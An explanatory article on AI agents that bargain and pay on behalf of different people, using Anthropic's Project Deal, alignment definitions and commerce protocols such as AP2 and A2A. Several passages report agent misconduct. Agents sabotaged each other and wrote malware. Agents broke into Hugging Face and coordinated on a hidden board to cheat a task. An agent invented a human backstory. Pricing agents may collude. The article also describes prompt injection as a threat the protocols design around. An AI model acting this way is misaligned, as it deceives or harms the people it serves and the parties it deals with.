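# AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate with other parties' AI agents, 2024 to 2026

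## One human, one AI, and what a second party's agent adds

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as searching, messaging and paying, to carry out a task. Since late 2024, technology companies have published protocols (shared message formats and rules) that let separately built agents find, message and pay each other. A few firms have also run markets in which agents bargain on both sides. Much of the research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, describes a single person and a single machine. Agents that bargain with each other for different people are a test of how widely that description applies.

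Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one such bargain. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a week-long classified-ads market as an experiment among staff in its San Francisco office. A Claude agent acting for an employee called Rowan posted that it wanted a bike of any kind and had up to $100 to spend. Another Claude agent, acting for a colleague called Celine, offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and bid $55. Celine's agent proposed to split the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Rowan had asked beforehand for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, so its messages included hat-tipping and tears.

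Once the market opened, the agents did not ask their humans for approval or advice, an arrangement Anthropic says it would not recommend outside an experiment. The company ran four copies of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. It does not say which copy this exchange came from, so the bike may never have been sold at that price.

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, so Rowan is the principal of the agent that bought the bike. From Rowan's side, Celine's agent is a counterparty agent, meaning an agent in the same dealing that acts for a different principal. A two-sided dealing is a negotiation or transaction with agents for different principals on both sides. Both agents in the bike sale ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same company set them up, but they are still counterparties because they act for different people. When Anthropic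 had earlier put a Claude agent in charge of a small office shop, only one side of the dealings had an agent. The customers were humans typing for themselves, and some of them promptly tried to make the agent misbehave.

### Three kinds of contact

The word "multi-agent" causes some confusion because it covers several settings in which agents meet other agents. In a pipeline, agents pass work to one another, usually under one owner. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration system of this sort, in which a consumer's assistant confers with specialised groups of agents for travel, retail, finance and health care. If the travel agents and the finance agents conflict, one consumer's wishes settle the matter, at least in principle.

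Some agents in the same system could also contact networks that represented businesses, so a user's agent could be dealing with a company's agent. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) gives the example of a personal agent that negotiates with the agent of a demonstration hotel, the Seabreeze Inn. Each side has a reservation price, which is the most the guest would pay or the least the hotel would accept, and may not want the other to learn it. A real hotel would presumably use the same agent with every guest, and so would gain far more practice and data than a guest who books a few nights a year.

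On a shared platform, agents with many different owners can all deal with one another. Project Deal was a market of this kind. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports another, a later book swap among 201 Anthropic employees in six offices. The platform's operator also affects the outcome, even though it doesn't trade with anyone. In Project Deal, the operator's software looped through the agents at random and gave each a turn to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.

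A single purchase can combine these settings. A shopper's pipeline may compare hotels, check a budget and then send one agent to bargain with a hotel's agent. The shopper has authority over the whole pipeline but not over the hotel's agent.

### The one-overseer problem statement

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Definitions like this, in which alignment means that one AI does, or tries to do, what one human or operator wants, are one-overseer problem statements.

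The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying", because the definition concerns A's motive rather than its knowledge or skill. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned A would also try to find out what H prefers, and would weigh how much the choice matters to H against the nuisance of asking. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise and thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying". He deliberately kept the definition narrow because he wanted a name for the part he considered most urgent, and he saw working out which aims are worth having as a separate problem.

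The definition includes only A and H, so Celine counts only insofar as Rowan's wishes involve her. One participant in Project Deal asked to come across to colleagues as nice and not as a haggler, and another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An agent that tried to carry out either instruction would count as aligned, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one instruction to the other. The definition also treats the counterparty's agent as just part of A's environment, like a web page or a price list.

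In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano restated the idea as an AI trying to do what "you" want, and a few sentences later as one trying to do what "we" want. His stock example of failure was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The change from "you" to "we" makes no difference in that example, since practically nobody wants a world full of paperclips. It matters in a bike sale between Rowan and Celine, because Rowan gains from a lower price and Celine from a higher one, and they share no preference that would determine the price.

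Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put the one-human case into mathematical form. Researchers now often call their model an assistance game. A human, H, and a robot, R, play a game whose rewards depend on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human cares about. The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world and of θ, from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step *t* both players observe the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward:

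$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Each then sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and the round repeats. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

Because the payoffs are identical, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game has no rules about teaching or learning. In the paper's example, the human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so if θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each,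 the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. By showing her preference more accurately, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's, about two hundred times as much.

The bike sale does not fit this form, because a single reward that both sides share cannot represent a conflict over price. Let *b* be Rowan's reservation price and *s* Celine's. At a price *p*, Rowan gains *b* − *p* and Celine gains *p* − *s*. The gains add up to *b* − *s* whatever the price, so once a sale is certain, bargaining only moves money from one owner to the other. The reason to teach an agent also depends on whose agent it is. Rowan benefits from telling Rowan's own agent what *b* is, but is usually worse off if Celine's agent finds out. Rowan's agent began by announcing a budget of $100 to the whole market, which was useful information for a seller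 whether or not it was Rowan's limit for this particular bike.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their model to a robot that would try to maximise the collective utility of several humans with competing objectives. They likened this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested players. The extension still has a single robot serving the whole group, whereas no agent in the bike sale was meant to serve Rowan and Celine together.

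### Four cases of delegation

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced terms that can describe the sale. They describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They then classify cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order.

| Case | Who delegates to what | Example from ARCHES |
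|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One human to one AI system | By analogy, a chief executive who hands work to one employee |
| Single/multi | One human to several AI systems | A company's or government's fleet of systems |
| Multi/single | Several humans to one AI system | A committee that oversees one powerful system |
| Multi/multi | Several humans to several AI systems | Two self-driving cars and their two passengers |

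A "single human" in this scheme may be an institution, provided that it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger say it is an open question when an institution meets that condition. They count AI systems by what they call operational separation. Systems are distinct when each runs on its own physical or virtual unit, with plenty of communication inside the unit and comparatively little between units. Rowan's and Celine's agents shared a model, but each had its own instructions and they communicated only through messages in a Slack channel, so they seem to count as two.

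The bike sale is therefore a multi/multi case. The hotel booking is too, with the hotel counted as one of the "humans". A pipeline under one owner is single/multi. Both definitions in the previous section are for the single/single case.

A multi/multi system can arise without anyone planning it. If developers release several systems, each meant to serve a different person, the multi/multi case "immediately results", as Critch and Krueger put it, and the design process will not have accounted properly for how the systems affect one another. Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, not small trades like the sale of a second-hand bike, but their categories can be useful even to someone who doubts their forecasts. Researchers disagree about whether a faithful agent for each person would be enough.

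### What the sale asks that the one-human case does not

When one person uses one AI system, it hardly matters whom the system speaks for, because the only listener is the person who gave the instructions. Celine's agent, however, had to trust that Rowan's agent could commit Rowan to $65, and that authority rested on an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents in Project Deal also did not always act as representatives. One of them, while arranging a day out with an employee's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human online. An agent that receives such a message cannot easily tell whether it contains a fact about the principal or an invention. One proposed remedy is a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or agree to. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A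 Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic is considering signed documents of roughly this kind.

A second party's agent also raises the question of what each side owes the other. In an example from Critch and Krueger, two human employees, Alice and Bob, work for Alphacorp and Betacorp respectively. Alice knowingly offers to buy Betacorp's widgets for Alphacorp at a price Bob knows is exorbitant. Betacorp's shareholders would profit, but Bob might still refuse out of respect for the norm that Alice should represent her own employer properly. Under a problem statement with only one overseer, an AI agent in Bob's place would have a reason to refuse only if Betacorp happened to want it to.

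The bike sale raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The seller's agent may need to decide whether it should volunteer that a latch is faulty, or whether it may hold the buyer's agent to a misread price. Lawyers have long had to answer such questions about human representatives. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they do it as it works on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how to be loyal to the client without disregarding the counterparty.

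It is also unclear who should judge the joint result. Rowan can compare the $65 price with his budget of $100, and Celine can compare it with her asking price of $75, but neither comparison is enough to judge the deal as a whole. In another run of the market, where a smaller model represented Celine, Rowan got the same bike for $38. The two would presumably disagree about which result was better.

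The word "alignment" does not help much here because it is ambiguous for a set of AI systems. Critch and Krueger observe that it might mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholder, or that the set as a whole is aligned. The first can hold without the second, as when cars that each look after their own passenger together cause a traffic jam. For the bike, the first meaning makes the buyer and the seller the judges, and their interests are opposed. The second requires a judge whom neither of them appointed. Anthropic could be that judge in Project Deal because it had four runs to compare. In an ordinary market, there is no record of what the same goods would have sold for with other agents.

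### Dates

- November 2024: Anthropic releases the Model Context Protocol.
- April 2025: Google announces the Agent2Agent protocol.
- September 2025: Google announces the Agent Payments Protocol, and OpenAI and Stripe release the Agentic Commerce Protocol.
- December 2025: Anthropic runs Project Deal.
- 24 April 2026: Anthropic publishes the results.
- 23 September 2026: Cognizant publishes its arbiter for agents' transactions.
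- Late September 2026: Anthropic publishes its book-swap experiment, according to Clubic.
- October 2026: the Financial Times reports Anthropic's talks with law firms, which Colliander covers on 19 October.
- 19 November 2026: Cognizant presents its hotel negotiation and the Open Agentic Web Challenge.

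## How agents find, message and pay one another

Anthropic had put Rowan's and Celine's agents in the same Slack channel, so they did not have to look for each other. An agent that shops on the open web must find a seller, identify it, agree on an order and pay, and the seller's software must be able to handle each step. Several protocols now cover parts of this process, and their publishers designed some of them to work together.

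An invented purchase shows where each protocol is used, though a real one would probably use fewer of them. A user wants a certain pair of running shoes, is willing to pay up to $200, and tells her AI assistant to buy them while she is at work. The assistant finds a shop, agrees on $184 and pays. A few days later, the shop disputes the order.

### What the user signs before she leaves

When a person buys shoes online, her click on the "buy" button is the shop's evidence that she wanted them. If an agent buys them for her, the shop and the card issuer need other evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates as that evidence.

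A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. The credential provider (such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details), the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network check it. Either mandate can be open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, or closed, which approves one particular order.

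Since the user will be away, she approves two open mandates. Her open Checkout Mandate lists the product codes she would accept, such as those for the blue and red versions in her size, a quantity of one, and the shops she is willing to buy from. When the agent shows this mandate to a shop, it must hide the entries the shop does not need, such as the names of rival shops. Her open Payment Mandate lists the permitted payees and sets a maximum of 20000, since AP2 amounts are in cents.

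The open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document changes. Including it ties the $200 to this errand alone. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key. Only software with the matching private key can produce a valid signature, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour.

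The agent drafts all of this and passes it to a "trusted surface", an ordinary screen with no language model behind it. The screen shows the user the terms and asks her to confirm them, perhaps with a fingerprint. If the agent has misunderstood which shoes she wants and she does not notice, her approval of the wrong shoes will still be valid.

A mandate can be signed with a key linked to the user's own digital credential, or the company that supplies the agent can sign it after the user confirms. In the second case, the shop has to trust the supplier, and the signature proves only that the supplier vouches for the user's consent. AP2's sample mandates use a supplier's key.

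The first version of AP2 had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported. Version 0.2, which Google released in 2026, replaced these with open and closed forms of the two current types. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes payment with no human present as the main addition, but *Agents of Commerce*, an explainer on the original version, had already described a buyer who set terms in advance for running shoes that were about to go on sale.

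### Finding a shop and talking to its agent

A language model needs other software to look up a shoe price. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to use tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the available tools and the inputs each one needs. The agent picks a tool, sends the inputs and gets back a result. An agent shopping for shoes might search a product catalogue, then look up the user's size in her past orders. These tools don't need their own models or goals, though whoever runs the catalogue may well want to sell shoes.

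Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shop can publish a profile at a fixed address on its website so that agents can find it. Google and Shopify launched UCP in January 2026, according to First Pier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*. The profile lists what the shop's system can do, where to send requests and which payment methods it takes, and it may include keys for checking the shop's signatures. The agent's side has a profile too, and the two systems work out which features and versions they share. UCP also requires whoever defines a feature to control the web domain in the feature's name. According to the specification, this shows "provenance, not trust", meaning that it identifies who made the feature but doesn't establish whether anyone should rely on it.

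The shop in this example has a sales agent, so the user's agent can talk to it through the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google created A2A and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). An agent that uses A2A has an agent card, a small file that describes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. These details are claims by the card's owner.

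After reading the card, the user's agent sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The sales agent can then open a task, which has its own identification number, a history and a state. Bhagwat lists eight possible states: submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for a login, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Suppose the shoes normally cost $199 and the user's agent asks for a lower price. The task moves from "submitted" to "working", then to "waiting for input" when the sales agent asks whether last season's blue is acceptable. The user's agent accepts, and the task ends as "completed". Its output, which A2A calls an artifact, is a quote for $184.

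A2A treats the other agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent software, each side gets a card, a task number and the task's states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This suits negotiation, because the shop cannot read the $200 limit from the memory of the user's agent. It also means that the user's agent cannot check whether $184 is really the shop's lowest price. The design does not stop an agent from revealing its limit in a message, as Rowan's agent did with its budget.

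### Turning a quote into an order

To turn a quote in a chat message into an order that the shop's systems can fill, the agent's side opens a checkout session under UCP's *Checkout Capability*. The shop returns a list of items with their prices, a total and a status. The status is "incomplete" while the shop lacks information such as the delivery address, and changes to "ready for complete" once the shop has what it needs. If the shop needs something that only the buyer can provide, it sets the status to "requires escalation" and the agent gives her a link. The session ends as "completed" or "canceled".

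The agent can create, view, update, complete or cancel a checkout, but the shop's response is authoritative, and the agent may not replace the shop's total with its own calculation. None of these operations is a counter-offer, so the reduction to $184 has to come from a discount the shop applies or from a conversation outside the checkout. AP2's documentation describes a setup that allows such a conversation, in which a merchant's agent talks to the shopping agent over A2A and then passes the order to the shop's system through UCP. By default the user would still have to finish a UCP checkout by hand, but her agent can do it alone if the shop supports AP2 mandates.

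The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) does much the same job as UCP. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published it, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. According to OpenAI, when a user orders through ChatGPT, the order goes to the shop's server, and the shop accepts or declines it. The shop remains the merchant of record (the legal seller) under both protocols.

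ACP and AP2 set the spending limit at different times. In ACP, OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with an expiry and a maximum charge. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the maximum depends on what the user has already selected in ChatGPT. The user in this example would choose the $184 shoes, and that choice would determine the limit. In AP2, she sets her $200 limit before the agent has found any shoes, so the agent has more to decide.

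Both checkout protocols changed in 2026. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first product to use ACP, closed in March after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, according to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*. ACP continued, and a new version of its specification came out in April. Google's *UCP is expanding to new industries, starting with Lodging and Food* announced an extension that would in principle cover a booking like the one at the Seabreeze Inn.

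### Closing the mandates at $184

The shop now signs a checkout for one pair of blue shoes at $184. The agent writes two closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. The closed Checkout Mandate contains a hash of the shop's signed checkout. The closed Payment Mandate contains the same hash, an amount of 18400 cents, the name of the shop and the card to charge.

The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, confirms that the shop is a permitted payee and checks that the $184 price is within the $200 limit. It would have to refuse a price of $205. If these checks pass, the provider releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number and works only for this purchase. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that the hash matches its latest checkout and that the user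 allowed these shoes from this shop. The payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order. Ordinary code, not a language model, must perform all of these checks.

| Record | Who signs it | What it proves in this purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, or the agent's supplier on her behalf | The agent may buy these shoes from this shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user, or the agent's supplier on her behalf | The agent may pay this shop up to $200 |
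| Checkout | The shop | The shop offered the blue pair at $184 |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent | The agent accepted that exact order |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent | The agent approved $184 for that exact order |
| Checkout Receipt | The shop | The shop accepted the order, or gave a reason for refusing it |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |

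A user who is at her screen approves the closed mandates herself and does not need the open ones. If she is away, she may still have to come back, because a shop that cannot tell whether an order meets her conditions can return an error and ask for her direct approval.

The $200 figure is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop does not need to see it to check the order. This helps the user, since $200 may well be the most she would pay. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, and a shop that processes its own payments would also check the Payment Mandate and learn her limit. The price of this pair would already be fixed by then, but the shop might use the figure the next time it dealt with her agent.

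A limit of $200 per payment does not cap total spending. An agent that used the same open mandates at two shops could make two payments of $184, totaling $368, and both would pass. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The non-AI part of the agent's software must enforce this rule. Credential providers and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol does not require them to. For repeated purchases, such as monthly groceries, the user can set an overall budget.

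AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A malicious web page might still cause the user's agent to buy a worse pair from a permitted shop, if her mandate allowed that pair, but the agent could not spend more than $200 on it.

AP2's current specification, version 0.2, also does not cover a user's assistant handing the errand and its mandates to a specialised shopping agent. AP2's designers think the protocol could support this in principle.

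### Cards, stablecoins and receipts

The processor charges the card and signs a Payment Receipt, and the shop signs a Checkout Receipt with an order number. If nothing goes wrong, this completes the purchase for the user.

The shop also needs to know whether the software visiting its site is a customer's agent or some other bot. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the protocols around it, and the card networks have their own schemes. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its web requests so that the shop can recognise it. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them their own payment tokens. A recognised agent may still make a bad purchase. Recognising the agent lets the shop identify who is responsible for it, but the shop has to check the mandate to see what the user allowed.

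Mastercard has also worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user has authorised. It works with AP2. In April 2026, Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. The alliance announced that a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa would develop them into common specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Another group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents prove whom they act for. American Express supports the effort but is continuing with its own developer kit, so shops may have to deal with more than one scheme for a while.

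Card payments are a poor fit for very small sums. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published x402, a way to put a payment inside an ordinary web request. The name comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been little used for decades. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar), and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server verifies the payment and sends what the agent asked for.

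The user's agent might use x402 to pay a few cents for independent shoe reviews before it talks to the shop. An x402 payment shows that someone with access to a digital wallet approved it, but not that a person had authorised the agent to pay for the reviews. AP2's developers have published a sample that adds mandates to x402 payments to show this authorisation.

### When the shop disputes the order

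Suppose the shop refuses to send the shoes. It complains that its sales agent should never have gone below $190, and it questions whether a real customer placed the order. The card network, or whoever else settles the dispute, can ask for the mandates and receipts.

The adjudicator first checks that the records belong together by hashing the shop's signed checkout, comparing the result with the hashes in both closed mandates, and confirming that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the shop will find it hard to deny that it offered the blue pair at $184, because the offer was signed with its key and its receipt shows that the order was accepted. It will also find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority, because the open mandates show approval to buy these shoes from this shop for up to $200. The strength of this evidence depends on the security of the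 keys and, where the agent's supplier signed for the user, on the supplier's honesty.

The complaint about the $190 minimum is much harder to settle. AP2 has mandates for the buyer's agent but no equivalent record of what a shop has authorised its sales agent to accept, so the shop's signature on the checkout has to serve instead. If the shop's system automatically signs whatever the sales agent agrees to, the signature proves that the offer was made in the shop's name, but not whether the sales agent ignored its instructions, had none, or was tricked by the user's agent. The mandates do not include the bargaining messages. One side may still have a copy in the A2A task history, but AP2 does not make that history part of the evidence.

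The records also don't show whether $184 was a good price. AP2's own sample purchase, a $199 sneaker under a $200 limit, passes the same tests as the $184 pair. The records cannot show whether the shoes arrived, whether they matched their description, or whether the user understood the screen when she approved the mandates.

AP2 does not determine who should bear the loss, even when the records are complete. It leaves that to the payment networks and whatever rules apply between the parties, along with how long everyone must keep the records and how to retrieve them. Under the protocol, only the agent and the shop are expected to be able to produce the Checkout Mandate. If both had lost it, the card network might still have the Payment Mandate. That would show a $184 payment to this shop and a hash of the order, but nobody could work out from the hash that the order was for a pair of blue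 shoes.

### The protocols side by side

Several publishers have handed their protocols to others. UCP now has a Tech Council and a Governance Council, according to xpay's *UCP — Universal Commerce Protocol*. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as ACP's founding maintainers. In the table, "identity" means information about who an agent or business is, "authority" means evidence of what someone has permitted, and "price terms" means fields for an amount of money.

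| Protocol | Published | Governed now by | Connects | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation | An agent and a tool or data source | Authority to use the tool |
| A2A | Google, April 2025 | Linux Foundation | An agent and another agent | Identity; any price is just part of a message |
| x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 | x402 Foundation | A program and a web server that charges | Price terms |
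| AP2 | Google, September 2025 | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 | A shopping agent and a shop, with their payment companies | Authority and price terms |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | A buyer's agent and a shop | Price terms, and authority as a capped payment |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, October 2025 | Visa | An agent and a shop's website | Identity |
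| UCP | Google and Shopify, January 2026 | Tech Council and Governance Council | A platform, such as an app or agent, and a business | Identity and price terms; authority through AP2 |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google, 2026 | FIDO Alliance | A user's agent and the companies that handle the purchase | Authority |

### Who is at the other end, and what the agents owe each other

Of the eight protocols, only A2A has an agent at both ends by definition. Five of the others (AP2, ACP, UCP, x402 and Visa's protocol) connect a buyer's agent to a seller's server or website. The seller may also use an agent, since AP2 lets the shop use a language model and UCP can send its messages over A2A. But neither protocol requires the seller to have an agent, and an ordinary online shop with fixed prices can comply with both. UCP doesn't require the buyer to have one either. Salesforce's *Universal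 Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration* counts apps, procurement systems and other businesses as platforms, which is UCP's term for the buyer's side. Much of what people call commerce between agents may therefore involve only one agent, which places an order with an ordinary online shop.

In the specifications, "negotiate" rarely refers to money. In A2A, agents negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data. The operations listed in Tyk's *A2A protocol* are for sending messages and for following, listing or cancelling tasks, and an offer is sent as an ordinary message. UCP's negotiation is about versions and features. AP2's documentation includes a "Discovery & Negotiation" step, in which the agent deals with merchants to put together a cart, but the details are outside AP2's scope. Stripe describes ACP's building blocks as checkout, carts and product feeds, payment, login and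 order updates.

None of these documents appears to include rules on how an agent should bargain, when it may bluff or how much it should disclose. Under AP2's documentation, though, a shopping agent should pass on a merchant's offers to the user, which is a duty to the agent's own principal. UCP's rules on quantities come closest to a duty between the two sides. If a buyer's system orders fasteners by the pound and the shop sells them by the kilogram, neither side may convert the figure without telling the other. Those rules would not require Celine's agent to mention a faulty latch.

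## Three views on whether one overseer per agent is enough

In the hypothetical shoe purchase, the shop signed a checkout at $184 and then complained that its sales agent should never have gone below $190. The shop might blame its agent for ignoring or misunderstanding its instructions. It might blame the bargaining, since the two agents had opposed interests and each kept its price limit private. Or it might blame the lack of documentation, since AP2 gives the buyer's agent a signed mandate but gives the shop's agent nothing comparable.

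Researchers give general versions of all three views in writing about agents that work for different people. The faithful-agent view is that effort should go into each agent, the interaction view that it should go into what happens between agents, and the institutional view that it should go into the rules around them. One person can hold more than one of these views. Alan Chan and Gillian Hadfield, for example, co-wrote both of the 2025 works on which the interaction and institutional views mainly rest, although the longer one cautions that not all of its authors endorse every claim in it.

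### The faithful-agent view

On the faithful-agent view, developers should make each agent try to do what its principal wants, and make it good at doing so. Other parties' agents are part of its environment. If every party has such an agent, they are all well represented, and the remaining disagreements are the ones people have always had.

The reasoning draws heavily on the narrow definition of alignment in Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), published six years before the first agent protocol. Christiano treated an agent's motives as a separate problem, partly because he thought it the most urgent one and partly because he expected the subproblems he left out to need "totally different techniques". He did not claim that a faithful agent for each person would be enough for a market or a society.

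The point about techniques applies well to a sale. Getting a model to pursue its user's wishes is a machine learning problem, while how Rowan and Celine should share the gain from selling a used bike is a question for economists, lawyers or the two of them. If one definition covered both problems, it would be hard to tell when anyone had solved either.

He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. An assistant negotiating a lease for a tenant stays just as loyal when the landlord also has a capable assistant. If the landlord's assistant says "you have to sign today", the tenant's assistant treats this as a claim that may be a bluff and decides what it means for the tenant. By the same logic, an AI agent should treat a message from another party's agent as information about what that party wants or asserts, never as an order.

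An agent that reads "your budget is now $300" in a seller's message and acts on it has therefore failed its own principal, and that agent needs fixing whatever the cause. The definition also helps identify the cause. If the agent believed the words came from its user, it was still trying to serve her but lacked the skill to tell who sent them. If it began working for the seller, it was no longer aligned with her.

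The best evidence for this view is that many failures involving several agents look like failures of a single agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with contradictory instructions for the same software sabotaged each other. Anthropic's explanation starts with the example of a shopper who says "buy me new shoes". Any reasonable person understands that she also cares about the size, price and delivery date, but an agent may follow the literal instruction at the expense of everything else. Similarly, hardly anyone who asks for a software change wants malware, so an agent that writes some has misread its principal, even if other agents were involved.

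Something similar may hold for the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to come across the hidden message board they used to coordinate unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task. The failure may therefore have begun with individual agents, even though their coordination makes it look like a failure of the group.

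Much of the rest comes from plain unreliability. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that run several agents of their own, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) judged that most of the risk to such organisations currently comes from models that are not capable enough, and less from models that deceive strategically. More capable models should reduce that part of the problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, where one of four sources sometimes lied, newer models were better at working out whom to believe.

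Defenders of this view apply the same reasoning to a much larger case, in which fully automated companies trade with each other until the human economy has withered and even their shareholders have nothing. They argue that at some point a company must have used its resources against its own shareholders' interests, which it would not have done if its systems were really aligned with them. The outcome would therefore still involve a one-overseer failure. Some researchers add that coordination between well-aligned agents should be much like coordination between people. If so, work on existing human institutions may be worth more than a separate science of how agents behave in groups.

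### The interaction view

People who hold the interaction view agree that each agent should serve its principal well, but argue that harm can arise even when every agent does. The main statement of the view is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with more than forty authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues use "alignment" in Christiano's narrow sense. They set that problem aside because it arises with one agent just as it does with many, and study the risks that remain. They think even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives could produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes".

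"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' goals overlap. The three resulting failure modes are miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and still fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Each rule was sound, and both models shared the goal of letting the ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

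Conflict happens when agents' goals partly overlap and they end up with a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Economists describe such a result as off the Pareto frontier. If a buyer values a bike more than the seller does and the sale falls through, that is conflict, even if the agents were polite. Haggling over whether the bike should cost $55 or $65 is not conflict in this sense, because any change in the price leaves either the buyer or the seller worse off.

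An invented example shows how two faithful agents can get there. A seller would part with her bike for $50. Her agent knows that the buyer's limit lies between $50 and $100, with every figure equally likely, and it can make one final offer at a price *p*. The buyer's agent will accept if *p* is no higher than the limit, which has a probability of (100 − *p*)/50. The seller's expected gain is therefore

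$$(p - 50) \times \frac{100 - p}{50}$$

The seller's expected gain is highest at *p* = 75, where it is $12.50. A loyal and competent agent will therefore ask for $75 and lose the sale half the time, although there was almost always a price that would have suited both people. On average, the two sides could gain $25 between them, but they lose $6.25 of it even though neither agent makes a mistake. Hammond and colleagues cite the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite, who showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private information about what a good is worth to them, it is impossible to guarantee that they will make every worthwhile trade.

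Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and it usually harms a third party. The standard example is sellers who together keep prices high. Software may learn to do this because it is profitable, without its developers intending it.

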